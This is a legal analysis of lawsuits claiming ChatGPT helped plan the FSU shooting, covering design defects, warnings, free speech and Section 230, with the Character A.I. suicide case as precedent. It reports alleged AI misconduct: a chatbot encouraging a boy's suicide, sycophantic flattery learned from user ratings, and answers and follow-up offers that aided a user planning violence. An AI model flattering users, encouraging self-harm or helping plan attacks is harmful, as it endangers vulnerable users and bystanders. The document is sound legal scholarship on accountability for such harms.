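Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was fourteen when he started using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app's chatbots play characters, and Sewell mostly talked with ones from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 Sewell's parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told one of the characters, whom he believed he loved, that he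 could come home to her right away. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she said had helped build the technology. The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. But she found some support in Florida for treating apps as products.

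In Brookes v. Lyft (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any ideas in it. The case is useful to Joshi because the injured person was not the app's user, but it is less useful because the app could have distracted the driver whatever words it displayed.

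Conway then divided Garcia's complaints in a similar way. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about design:

- The app did not check users' ages.
- It had no way to report problems.
- Its characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering and appearing to type.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.

Conway held that Character A.I. was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

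Conway also let the negligence claims proceed. She rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its chatbot gave it a special relationship with Sewell. But she applied the zone-of-risk test from McCain, the buried-cable case, and found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. The FSU plaintiffs can cite this finding against OpenAI's argument about duty, although in Sewell's case the user harmed himself and no third person committed a crime. On free speech, Conway said only that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

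The defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. FIRE, a free speech group, thinks Judge Conway gave the First Amendment only "a cursory analysis". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product.

Conway's order does not bind the judges in Tallahassee, but they may find it persuasive because she applied the same Florida law to a similar technology. Her Florida authority, however, was limited to the trial court ruling about Lyft and a magistrate judge's recommendation about the dating app Grindr, which the district judge never adopted because the parties ended the case first.

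Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits but thought it might give plaintiffs "false hope" about the outcome. More suits have followed, including seven filed in California's state courts in 2025 that blame OpenAI for users' suicides, by George Mason University's count. Florida's own suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, also includes a strict liability claim, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026).

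The state's suit could matter more to Joshi than another ruling like Conway's. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026, p. 1), in a Florida circuit court in Highlands County. An appeal could produce a Florida appellate decision on whether ChatGPT is a product, which the federal judges would normally follow. That decision is unlikely to come before they rule on OpenAI's motions.

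### Florida's test for a defective design

Florida's leading case on defective design is Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015). William Aubin developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after working around building materials that contained the company's asbestos. Florida's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The court refused to make plaintiffs prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as the newer Restatement would, but either side can still offer such evidence.

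Joshi and Askins both plead this consumer-expectations test. As an alternative, they say that the risks of ChatGPT's design outweigh its benefits. Joshi's complaint lists fourteen possible safeguards, and Askins's lists sixteen. Several of these, such as independent audits and delaying risky releases, are company practices, not product features, so they fit a negligence claim better. Others have little to do with Ikner. For example, Joshi suggests filters to catch users who trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but does not allege that Ikner did this.

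In April 2025, few ordinary consumers would have expected ChatGPT to help plan a massacre, but most would probably have expected it to answer questions about lunch crowds and gun safeties. The plaintiffs' best argument is that expectations also depend on what a company tells the public, a point the court stressed in Aubin. Someone who had read that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to enable violence would expect more caution from it than from a search engine.

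OpenAI can answer with Trespalacios v. Valor (1986), a case about a mass shooting in Miami. A Florida appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the business that supplied the shotgun, because the gun was not defective. A shotgun is supposed to fire when someone pulls the trigger, and OpenAI would argue that ChatGPT is likewise supposed to answer questions. The plaintiffs would reply that a gun cannot detect its owner's plans, whereas ChatGPT had months of Ikner's messages.

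OpenAI might also argue that chatbots are too complicated for consumers to have useful expectations about them. In Cavanaugh v. Stryker (2020), another Florida appeals court declined to use the consumer-expectations test for a complex medical device that patients could get only through a doctor. The comparison looks weak because people use ChatGPT directly.

### Keeping the user engaged

Joshi alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking when it should have refused, interrupted or challenged them. She says it accepted Ikner's framing, elaborated on it and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged. Askins quotes two examples. After describing how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, ChatGPT offered to break down how it would play out in Florida or how students and faculty might feel. After another answer, it invited Ikner to ask how coverage varies between types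 of institution.

Ordinary consumers know that ChatGPT offers to continue conversations, and many find these offers useful. They would be less likely to expect it to cheerfully offer more detail about a shooting at the user's own university. A simple change could make the design safer by stopping such offers once a conversation turned to mass violence.

That change might not have made much difference. The excerpts do not show Ikner accepting either offer, and ChatGPT had already given him the main answer each time. To connect this defect to the deaths, the plaintiffs would need to show that an offer led him to ask something he then used, such as when the student union was busiest.

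### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. Askins describes how it can arise in training. People rate sample replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they rate highly. Because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even when the user is wrong or unwell.

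Askins alleges that OpenAI's engineers can turn ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users up or down. This makes flattery a fairly good candidate for a design defect, because a general tendency to agree is a property of the model, while a reply about a student union is information. Flattery also resembles the human mannerisms in Garcia.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is an episode in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days, after users posted examples of the model's extravagant flattery. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said such replies could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

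In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off" before launch. The company launched it anyway because users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Joshi and Askins both quote these admissions, but the dates are a serious problem for them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Earliest of Ikner's messages in the logs that the Florida Phoenix reviewed |
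| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases two newer models, o3 and o4-mini |
| 17 April 2025 | The FSU shooting |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the flattering GPT-4o update |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The update came out eight days after the shooting, so it cannot have affected what ChatGPT told Ikner. The plaintiffs can still use the episode to show that OpenAI could adjust how much ChatGPT flattered users. OpenAI also said in the May account that its pre-release tests included none specifically for sycophancy. That gap presumably existed before the shooting too, so it may be more useful to the plaintiffs than the update.

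Neither Joshi's nor Askins's original complaint identifies the model Ikner used. Askins refers only to "the model utilized by Ikner". Joshi mentions at least six models, including GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released to software developers but not yet put into ChatGPT. GPT-4o is the most likely candidate for much of the period because it was ChatGPT's usual model, but Ikner's messages began before it existed, and he may have used several models. OpenAI's records should show which ones he used once the plaintiffs obtain them in discovery. Until then, the plaintiffs can't easily say how flattering his version was or what testing it had undergone.

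The safer design would be a model that disagrees more often. OpenAI would have some trouble calling this impractical, since it restored a less flattering version of GPT-4o within days of complaints about the flattery. The plaintiffs would still find it harder to connect the flattery to the shooting than to show that a safer design was possible.

### Failing to link the warning signs

Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "did not connect the dots" between Ikner's conversations. As an alternative, she proposes a memory that indexes a user's subjects, behavior and mood so that the system can recognize a dangerous pattern.

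ChatGPT already had a memory feature, so the plaintiffs can ask why it recalled Ikner's conversion to Christianity but did not treat his interest in guns and massacres as a reason for caution. For most of the period, however, the feature relied mainly on a short list of saved facts. On 10 April 2025, a week before the shooting, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally. The change applied at first to paying users, and neither complaint alleges that Ikner was one.

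Ordinary consumers probably would not have expected ChatGPT to keep an index of their moods, and many would have objected if they had found out. Megan Garcia (2025) testified to a US Senate committee about chatbot design and complained of "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The FSU plaintiffs want a chatbot to build something quite similar for safety reasons.

A more modest design would help the plaintiffs more. Before answering a question about crowds, ChatGPT could check only what the user had recently written, without keeping a lasting record of it. How well this worked would depend on the time between Ikner's questions. If he asked about the student union in the same conversation as a question about massacres, ordinary users might well expect ChatGPT to notice, but fewer would expect that if the questions were weeks apart.

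Askins alleges that earlier versions of ChatGPT were more cautious. She says OpenAI began to soften its refusals in May 2024, when it published its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. She alleges that later revisions narrowed the list of forbidden topics further. If an older version would have refused Ikner's questions about shootings, the plaintiffs would have an example of a safer design. They would need to test that version on his actual messages to find out whether it would have refused. OpenAI could reply that the older version also refused many harmless questions.

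### Failing to escalate

Joshi says that when ChatGPT detects a risk to others, it should pause the conversation and pass it to a human moderator, who could decide whether to call the police. Askins treats OpenAI's existing process for doing this as a feature of ChatGPT and alleges that it was defective.

A judge could divide this claim in two. The software that flags conversations is part of the system OpenAI designed, so a plaintiff can plausibly argue that the product should have included better flagging software. The people who read flagged conversations perform a service, so if they were careless or too few, the natural claim is negligence. OpenAI would also object that the plaintiffs were using product law to create a duty to report, which Florida's courts refused to impose on psychiatrists.

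The pause avoids much of that objection. A version of ChatGPT that stopped answering Ikner while it waited for a reviewer would have withheld information from him even if nobody called the police. Banks do something similar when they hold suspicious payments until someone has checked them. Consumers know that banks do this, but it is less clear that ChatGPT's users expected it in 2025.

### Missing warnings

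A manufacturer can also be liable for a product with inadequate warnings. Joshi and Askins allege that OpenAI did not disclose that ChatGPT might reinforce delusions, help violent users or miss signs of danger. Such a warning would describe the product's general risks, unlike a warning about Ikner himself, which OpenAI said in September it had no duty to give, according to Law360.

The difficulty is finding someone who would have acted on the warning. Conway explained in *Garcia* that, under Florida law, people who did not read a product's warnings cannot blame their injuries on inadequate warnings. Conway let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Garcia did not have to show that she usually followed warnings.

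In the FSU cases, Ikner was an adult who had no reason to heed a warning that ChatGPT might help him. A warning is also unlikely to have kept Chabba out of the student union. Joshi says that warnings would have helped users, bystanders, the police and OpenAI detect danger earlier. Including OpenAI makes little sense, because she argues that the company already knew the risks. A relative of Ikner's might have looked at his conversations after reading a warning, but neither woman alleges that a relative would have done so.

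Part of Joshi's warning claim seems to belong to a different kind of case, such as one in which ChatGPT encouraged a stalker. It refers to "fixation on identifiable individuals" and to content aimed at them, but Joshi does not allege that Ikner was fixated on her husband. The warning claim is probably the weakest of the strict liability claims, though Joshi could improve it by saying more specifically who would have acted on a warning.

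### The student union's busy hours

Conway's distinction between design and content is hard to apply to ChatGPT's answer about the student union, assuming that the answer was true and that Ikner had already written enough to worry a sensible reader.

If the plaintiffs' complaint is about ChatGPT's answer itself, they should lose. The answer is information, and the Ninth Circuit refused in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* to treat even dangerously false information as a product. If a new student asked the same question and got the same answer, nobody would think ChatGPT was defective.

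The plaintiffs can say instead that the defect was ChatGPT's failure to take the earlier messages into account. They would be asking OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the union's busy hours to someone who had been asking about school shootings, not to remove that information for everyone. Such a defect sounds more like a faulty safety mechanism than a book with harmful content. This argument also explains why the same answer could be harmless for one user and dangerous for another.

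OpenAI's best reply is that the proposed mechanism matters only because of the content of ChatGPT's answers. A chatbot can lack an age check, and an app can be distracting, regardless of content. But the mechanism the plaintiffs want would have to detect that ChatGPT's answer contained information that was dangerous in Ikner's hands and withhold it. If that counts as design, a plaintiff could turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about a missing filter. The mushroom enthusiasts, for example, could have blamed their book's errors on the publisher's defective system for checking facts.

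Conway said that design defects made the harmful conversations possible, but her reasoning has no clear limit, because every chatbot reply depends on some design choice. A judge who wanted to follow her without abandoning Winter could ask whether the alleged defect was a general failure to respond to danger or just a failure to withhold one fact. The plaintiffs would then do better to plead a pattern of answers than to concentrate on the one about the student union.

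The answer about busy hours is perhaps the plaintiffs' strongest link to the deaths, but it is also the closest to pure information. Flattery is easier to describe as a design feature, but its link to the deaths is weaker. A judge might still let the design claims go forward for now, as Conway did, and wait for evidence about how ChatGPT handled Ikner's earlier messages before deciding whether the answer about busy hours was pure information or the result of a design defect.

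## Whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech

Even if Florida law allows the plaintiffs' claims, the First Amendment may block them. The amendment restrains government, but the US Supreme Court held in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) that it also limits the damages courts can award in private lawsuits. Having to pay damages for what it printed would make a newspaper about as cautious as having to pay a fine.

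Little of OpenAI's free speech argument is public. In October, Joshi told the court that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its "conduct", according to Law360's summary. If "conduct" was her own word, she is probably arguing that her lawsuit is about how OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT, not the content of its answers.

The closest published guide to OpenAI's side is the motion Character Technologies filed in Garcia, the Orlando suit over a teenager's suicide. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, the company argued that all of Garcia's claims had to fail because she was suing over expressive content, which the First Amendment protects unless it falls into a category such as incitement or obscenity. AEI agrees that courts have usually dismissed such suits at the pleading stage. OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave Ikner factual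 answers and encouraged nothing illegal, which would fit the same argument.

To win on free-speech grounds, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT's output is speech, that the company can claim protection for it, and that it does not fall into a category of unprotected speech. The judge may not decide these issues, because federal courts normally avoid constitutional questions when they can resolve a case on other grounds. A ruling that Florida law recognizes none of the claims would probably leave the speech question open.

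### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

In May 2025, Judge Conway declined to treat the output of Character Technologies' chatbots as speech. Courthouse News reported that she thought the defendants had given no good reason to count "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as speech. The company had pointed out that courts protect other new media, such as video games, but in Conway's view it had not explained how a chatbot resembles them. Her ruling applied only "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence.

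Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, thinks Conway was plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. In his view, she could reasonably have asked who was speaking, but not whether there was any speech.

The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, replies that speech requires human intention, which a chatbot's output lacks. It relies, as Conway did, on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court said a company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. Barrett wondered whether that would still be true if the company left the decision to an AI tool, since perhaps no human would have made an expressive choice.

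Barrett was only raising a question, and her concurrence is not binding. AEI also objects that she was discussing software that sorts posts written by other people, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. That difference could help OpenAI, because a chatbot's answer looks more like speech than a decision to hide a post does. It could also help the plaintiffs, since OpenAI's engineers know less about what ChatGPT will say than a moderator knows about what a post says.

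The best reason to treat ChatGPT's output as speech is that states could otherwise censor it. Florida could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor or explain how to vote by mail, and OpenAI could not object on free speech grounds. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Judge Conway to let a higher court review her ruling immediately, partly because so many people now use AI to find information and communicate. The case settled before a higher court could review the ruling.

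No later ruling appears to have settled whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, let another suit over ChatGPT and a killing go ahead, but he did not rule on speech. In that suit, Emily Lyons alleges that the chatbot deluded a mentally ill man, who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that the dispute was about whether the federal case should wait for a similar one in state court.

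### OpenAI's speech and its users' right to hear it

OpenAI could claim ChatGPT's answers as its own speech because it decides how to train its models, publishes rules for how they should behave, and adjusts them when it dislikes the results. A newspaper publisher has free speech rights in articles it has never read, so it may not matter that nobody at OpenAI chose the words Ikner saw. The weak point in this comparison is that a reporter did choose the words in the newspaper's articles.

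OpenAI could instead rely on its users' right to receive information, which avoids the question of who is speaking. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights to assert, although the foreign governments that sent it did not. On that reasoning, people could have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no speech rights.

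Character Technologies made this argument, and Conway accepted part of it. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law that stopped young men from buying beer. This helped the company very little, because the users' right is to receive speech, and she was not prepared to call the output speech.

Ikner's rights as a reader are an awkward defense of ChatGPT's answers, since he allegedly used those answers to kill people. Goldman was similarly uneasy about invoking the rights of a boy who had killed himself. OpenAI would do better to emphasize its other users, because if it has to pay for telling Ikner when the student union was busy, it may stop answering such questions from anyone. This worry is more serious if the duty is broad. A rule against telling anyone when buildings are crowded would affect millions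 of people, but very few would be affected if the rule covered only users who had just been asking about school massacres.

### Incitement and the Brandenburg test

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, said at a rally that there might have to be "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969). It held that a state cannot punish advocacy of lawbreaking unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

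The incitement test is hard to meet. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), police were clearing a street after an antiwar demonstration when Gregory Hess said the protesters would take the street later. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because, at worst, he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time.

ChatGPT's alleged replies come closer to meeting Brandenburg's imminence requirement than most speech does, since Ikner allegedly used the chatbot minutes before he opened fire. But a reply about news coverage or a gun's safety does not advocate anything, and the plaintiffs have quoted no message that urged him to attack. The plaintiffs would also have to show that someone meant to cause violence, but ChatGPT is not a person whose intent a court can assess, and nobody alleges that OpenAI's staff wanted a shooting.

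The plaintiffs can argue that Brandenburg is the wrong test. It was designed for people who advocate violence, and a person can help with a crime without advocating it. A bank employee who tells a robber the vault code has not advocated robbery, but nobody thinks the First Amendment protects him. In United States v. Hansen (2023), the Supreme Court said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. The employee has that intent if he knows about the robbery, but not if he mistakes the robber for a locksmith.

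That is a problem for the plaintiffs because negligence and strict liability do not require intent, but the usual exceptions to free speech do. Courts have ruled both ways when a plaintiff blames a killing on someone's words.

### Television violence: Zamora v. CBS

In June 1977 Ronny Zamora, a teenager in Miami Beach, shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbor, Elinor Haggart. He and his parents sued the three big television networks, alleging that ten years of watching violent programs had made him a sociopath. Judge Hoeveler dismissed the suit in *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979) because Florida law did not impose the duty of care the family claimed, and because imposing it would violate the First Amendment.

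Hoeveler noted that the family had not identified any program that incited Zamora. He wrote that broadcasters would be taking a risk by showing *Hamlet* or a John Wayne film if they had to worry about every susceptible viewer. He also asked why a federal court should "create such a wide expansion in the law of torts in Florida". OpenAI made a very similar argument in November, saying that established law recognizes no claims of this kind.

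Zamora is a poor precedent for a private conversation. The networks broadcast the same programs to millions of people and knew nothing about the boy watching them, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies for Ikner and could draw on his earlier messages. The plaintiffs in Zamora were the killer and his family, and Hoeveler thought their case was even weaker because the person suing had committed the crime. The FSU plaintiffs are victims, and they also identify particular answers.

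One of his objections still has some force. He complained that the family's theory gave the networks no usable standard, since nobody could say how much violence was too much. A judge in Tallahassee might want to know how many questions about Columbine a user can ask ChatGPT before it has to stop discussing guns. Zamora is a 1979 ruling by a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, but it is from Florida, concerns a killing, and ended at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

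### A manual for murder: Rice v. Paladin

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Trevor's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry, hoping to inherit the $2 million the boy had received in a settlement for his injuries. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a 130-page instruction book for contract killers, and followed many of its directions closely. The victims' families sued the book's publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

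Paladin took the unusual risk of agreeing, for the purposes of its defense, that it had meant the book to train murderers, and argued that the First Amendment protected the book anyway, as Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* explains. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, reversed that decision in Luttig's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). The court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is justified, which Brandenburg protects, from preparing people to commit it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Hit Man Manual*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

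The plaintiffs can cite Rice to show that factual instructions may be unprotected even when they do not amount to incitement under Brandenburg. A chatbot's reply is also more tailored than a book. *Hit Man*, the book in Rice, contained nothing specific to the house where the Horns lived, but ChatGPT allegedly answered a question about the building where Chabba died.

But *Rice* is much less useful to the plaintiffs because Paladin conceded intent. The Fourth Circuit acknowledged that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability when a publisher only foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information. Otherwise, publishers of chemistry textbooks and crime novels would risk liability. *Hit Man* also had hardly any legitimate use, while the alleged answers about the student union and the handgun would be useful to thousands of innocent people. *Rice* therefore supports the negligence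 claims less than it supports a claim that OpenAI knowingly helped Ikner, which Mall would struggle to prove.

### "Gun for hire": Braun v. Soldier of Fortune

Braun v. Soldier of Fortune (1992) may be more important than Zamora or Rice, because it comes from the Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings on the First Amendment bind the judges in Tallahassee. The decision also upheld a negligence verdict.

In 1985 *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and military enthusiasts, ran an advertisement from Michael Savage headed "GUN FOR HIRE". Savage described himself as a professional mercenary, mentioned "other special skills" and said he would consider all jobs. Richard Braun's business partner hired Savage to have Braun killed. One of Savage's associates shot Braun dead outside his home near Atlanta and wounded his sixteen-year-old son. Braun's sons sued the magazine and won, and were awarded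 about $4.4 million after the trial judge cut the punitive damages.

The Eleventh Circuit held that the First Amendment allows liability for negligently publishing an advertisement, but only if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the advertisement itself, without the publisher having to investigate. This standard is a compromise between ordinary negligence, which might require a magazine to check every advertiser, and Brandenburg, which would require proof that the magazine intended Braun's death.

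The wording of the advertisement mattered a great deal. In 1989 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had thrown out a $9.4 million verdict against the same magazine over another killing because that advertisement, which offered the services of former Marines for "high risk assignments", was ambiguous.

Braun helps the FSU plaintiffs because it shows that someone can be liable in negligence for words without intending harm. They could argue that the conversation as a whole made the danger as apparent as the phrase "gun for hire" did in Braun. OpenAI would have two good replies. First, Braun concerned commercial advertising, which the First Amendment protects less than other speech, and ChatGPT was not advertising anything to Ikner. Second, each of Ikner's questions looks fairly innocent on its own, and combining them is arguably the kind of investigation that the Eleventh Circuit did not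 require.

The second reply depends on what counts as a single document. Nobody could read all of Ikner's messages in the few seconds a magazine's staff would need to read Savage's advertisement. But a judge could reasonably treat a short exchange about massacres and crowds as dangerous on its face, so the amended complaints would be considerably stronger on this point if they gave dates and times for the messages.

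### Speech to an audience of one

Zamora, Rice and Braun all concerned material for the public. Speech to one person can get less protection when it has nothing to do with public debate. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit agency falsely told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed heavier damages than it would have allowed against a newspaper, largely because the report was a private matter. ChatGPT's answer about lunchtime crowds contributed no more to public debate than the credit report did. But unlike the credit report, the answer was apparently true, and courts are much more reluctant to penalize true speech.

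Private speech can also be criminal. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defense and upheld her conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by text message and telephone, to go through with his suicide. Her case suggests that words alone can be enough for a conviction when the speaker knows what the listener is about to do and pushes him toward it. The case is harder for Joshi to rely on because Carter knew what her boyfriend was planning and wanted him to do it, while ChatGPT's quoted replies show no such knowledge or aim.

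A judge who considered ChatGPT's answers one at a time would probably find most of them protected. The plaintiffs' case looks stronger if the judge sees a private exchange with a user who has shown signs of being dangerous as more like personal assistance than publication. Binding precedent neither requires that view nor clearly rules it out.

### Section 230 and the dangerous subscriber

Section 230 is a separate defense that, unlike the First Amendment, can protect a company even when the speech itself is unlawful. A company qualifies if it runs an online service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and "another information content provider" supplied that information. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

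The published summaries of OpenAI's motions in the FSU cases do not mention Section 230, so it is unclear whether the company has invoked it. Character Technologies did not rely on the statute in its motion in Garcia, although Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, writes that the judge rejected immunity under it.

If OpenAI does raise Section 230, it can cite a strong Florida precedent for reading the law broadly. In Doe v. America Online (2001), a mother alleged that Richard Russell had sexually abused her eleven-year-old son and then used America Online's chat rooms to sell images of the abuse. She said the company had received complaints about Russell but had neither warned him nor closed his account. Florida's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Section 230 barred her negligence claim. The dissenters thought Congress could not have meant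 to protect a company that knew about such conduct and did nothing.

Doe resembles the claim that OpenAI should have suspended Ikner's account, and Doe's mother had stronger facts because she alleged that America Online had received complaints. But Russell used America Online to communicate with other people, while Ikner's messages went only to ChatGPT, so publishing them harmed no one. Most of the words the plaintiffs complain about are ChatGPT's replies. The federal judges also do not have to follow the Florida Supreme Court's interpretation of Section 230, because it is a federal statute.

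### Who creates a chatbot's answer

In her *Complaint*, Joshi gives two reasons why OpenAI should not have this immunity (she miscites Section 230 as section 203). She says ChatGPT converses, reasons and analyzes, unlike a "passive repository" of other people's information. She also says OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses to train the chatbot.

Her point about training is an odd choice, because most of the text used to train a language model comes from other people's books and websites, and OpenAI's claim to immunity is strongest there. A better argument would be that OpenAI is responsible for the answers because they did not exist until ChatGPT wrote them.

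The case for protecting chatbots starts from the fact that computers have long rearranged other people's words. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents generative AI as a neutral "pipe" for content. O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016) is probably the decision that best fits this argument. A Google search result ran together text from two court cases, making it look as though Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else and Google had only displayed an automatic excerpt. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT does the same on a larger scale, particularly if it took the student union's busy hours from a website.

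But copying a fact from a website is different from writing a new sentence about it. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and the law still holds them responsible for what they say. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect chatbots, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in 2023, during oral argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations.

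The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that nobody neatly fits the statutory definition of a provider of information. The user does not write the answer, the developer does not choose it, and the model is not a legal person. But a company needs to be responsible only "in part" for information to count as its provider. OpenAI built the system that composed ChatGPT's replies, which ought to make it a provider of at least some of them. The argument would be weaker for a reply that only repeated the opening hours listed on a website.

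Recent rulings in other cases mostly favor plaintiffs. In Bouck v. Meta, a suit over fraudulent ads, a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of the ads, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). In a case against the data broker LiveRamp, another court said immunity is unavailable to a defendant that "contributes to or shapes the content at issue". Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, criticized the word "shapes", which could cover almost any website that organizes what its users post. Both cases were at an early stage, neither involved a chatbot's conversation, and neither ruling binds a court in Florida.

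### Claiming the speech and disowning it

OpenAI would have some trouble using both defenses at once. If ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech, Section 230 does not apply, because it covers only content that someone else provided. The Third Circuit reasoned this way in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges held that TikTok could not claim its recommendations were somebody else's speech, because under Moody a company's choice of posts is its own expression.

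Defendants can plead inconsistent defenses, but judges notice the inconsistency. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies stressed its listeners' rights partly to avoid saying who was speaking. OpenAI could also stress listeners' rights, or it could leave out Section 230, which may be wiser because the statute fits poorly.

Joshi has the opposite problem. She argues that OpenAI creates the information, so Section 230 doesn't protect it, but to overcome the First Amendment defense she may want to argue, as Garcia's lawyers did, that no human being is expressing anything. These positions are easier to reconcile than OpenAI's. A factory owner is responsible for the noise the machines make, even though the noise doesn't express the owner's opinions. Conway and Goldman disagree about whether a fluent answer to a question is at all like factory noise.

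### Whether a design claim avoids both defenses

The plaintiffs say most of their claims are about ChatGPT's design. Design claims have overcome a Section 230 defense when the harm did not depend on anyone's words. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued over Snapchat's "speed filter", which let their sons display how fast they were driving shortly before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents blamed Snap for building a dangerous feature, not for publishing a message.

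Courts disagree about how far to extend this idea. In 2026 Massachusetts's highest court let the state proceed with claims that Instagram's design harms children, but Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* notes that many courts are not taking that position. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Meta expects to win on appeal. It calls the plaintiffs' theory an attempt to "improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

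Relabeling a legal claim helps plaintiffs less against a First Amendment defense. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), a dead soldier's father sued a church that had picketed near the funeral, mainly for intentionally causing emotional distress. The Supreme Court ruled for the church because the father was seeking damages for what its signs said. Goldman argues similarly about chatbots. He thinks there is no real line between an app's defects and its ideas, and that developers' design choices are expressive.

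Goldman goes too far if he means that every design choice is speech. Sending a conversation to a human reviewer, for example, expresses nothing to the user. A better test is what OpenAI would have to change to avoid liability.

| What the plaintiffs blame | Would fixing it change what ChatGPT tells people? | Whose words are at issue? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer about the student union | Yes, ChatGPT would withhold it from some users | ChatGPT's, though the fact may come from a website |
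| Offers to say more about a shooting | Yes, ChatGPT would drop them | ChatGPT's |
| Flattery | Yes, ChatGPT would disagree more often | ChatGPT's |
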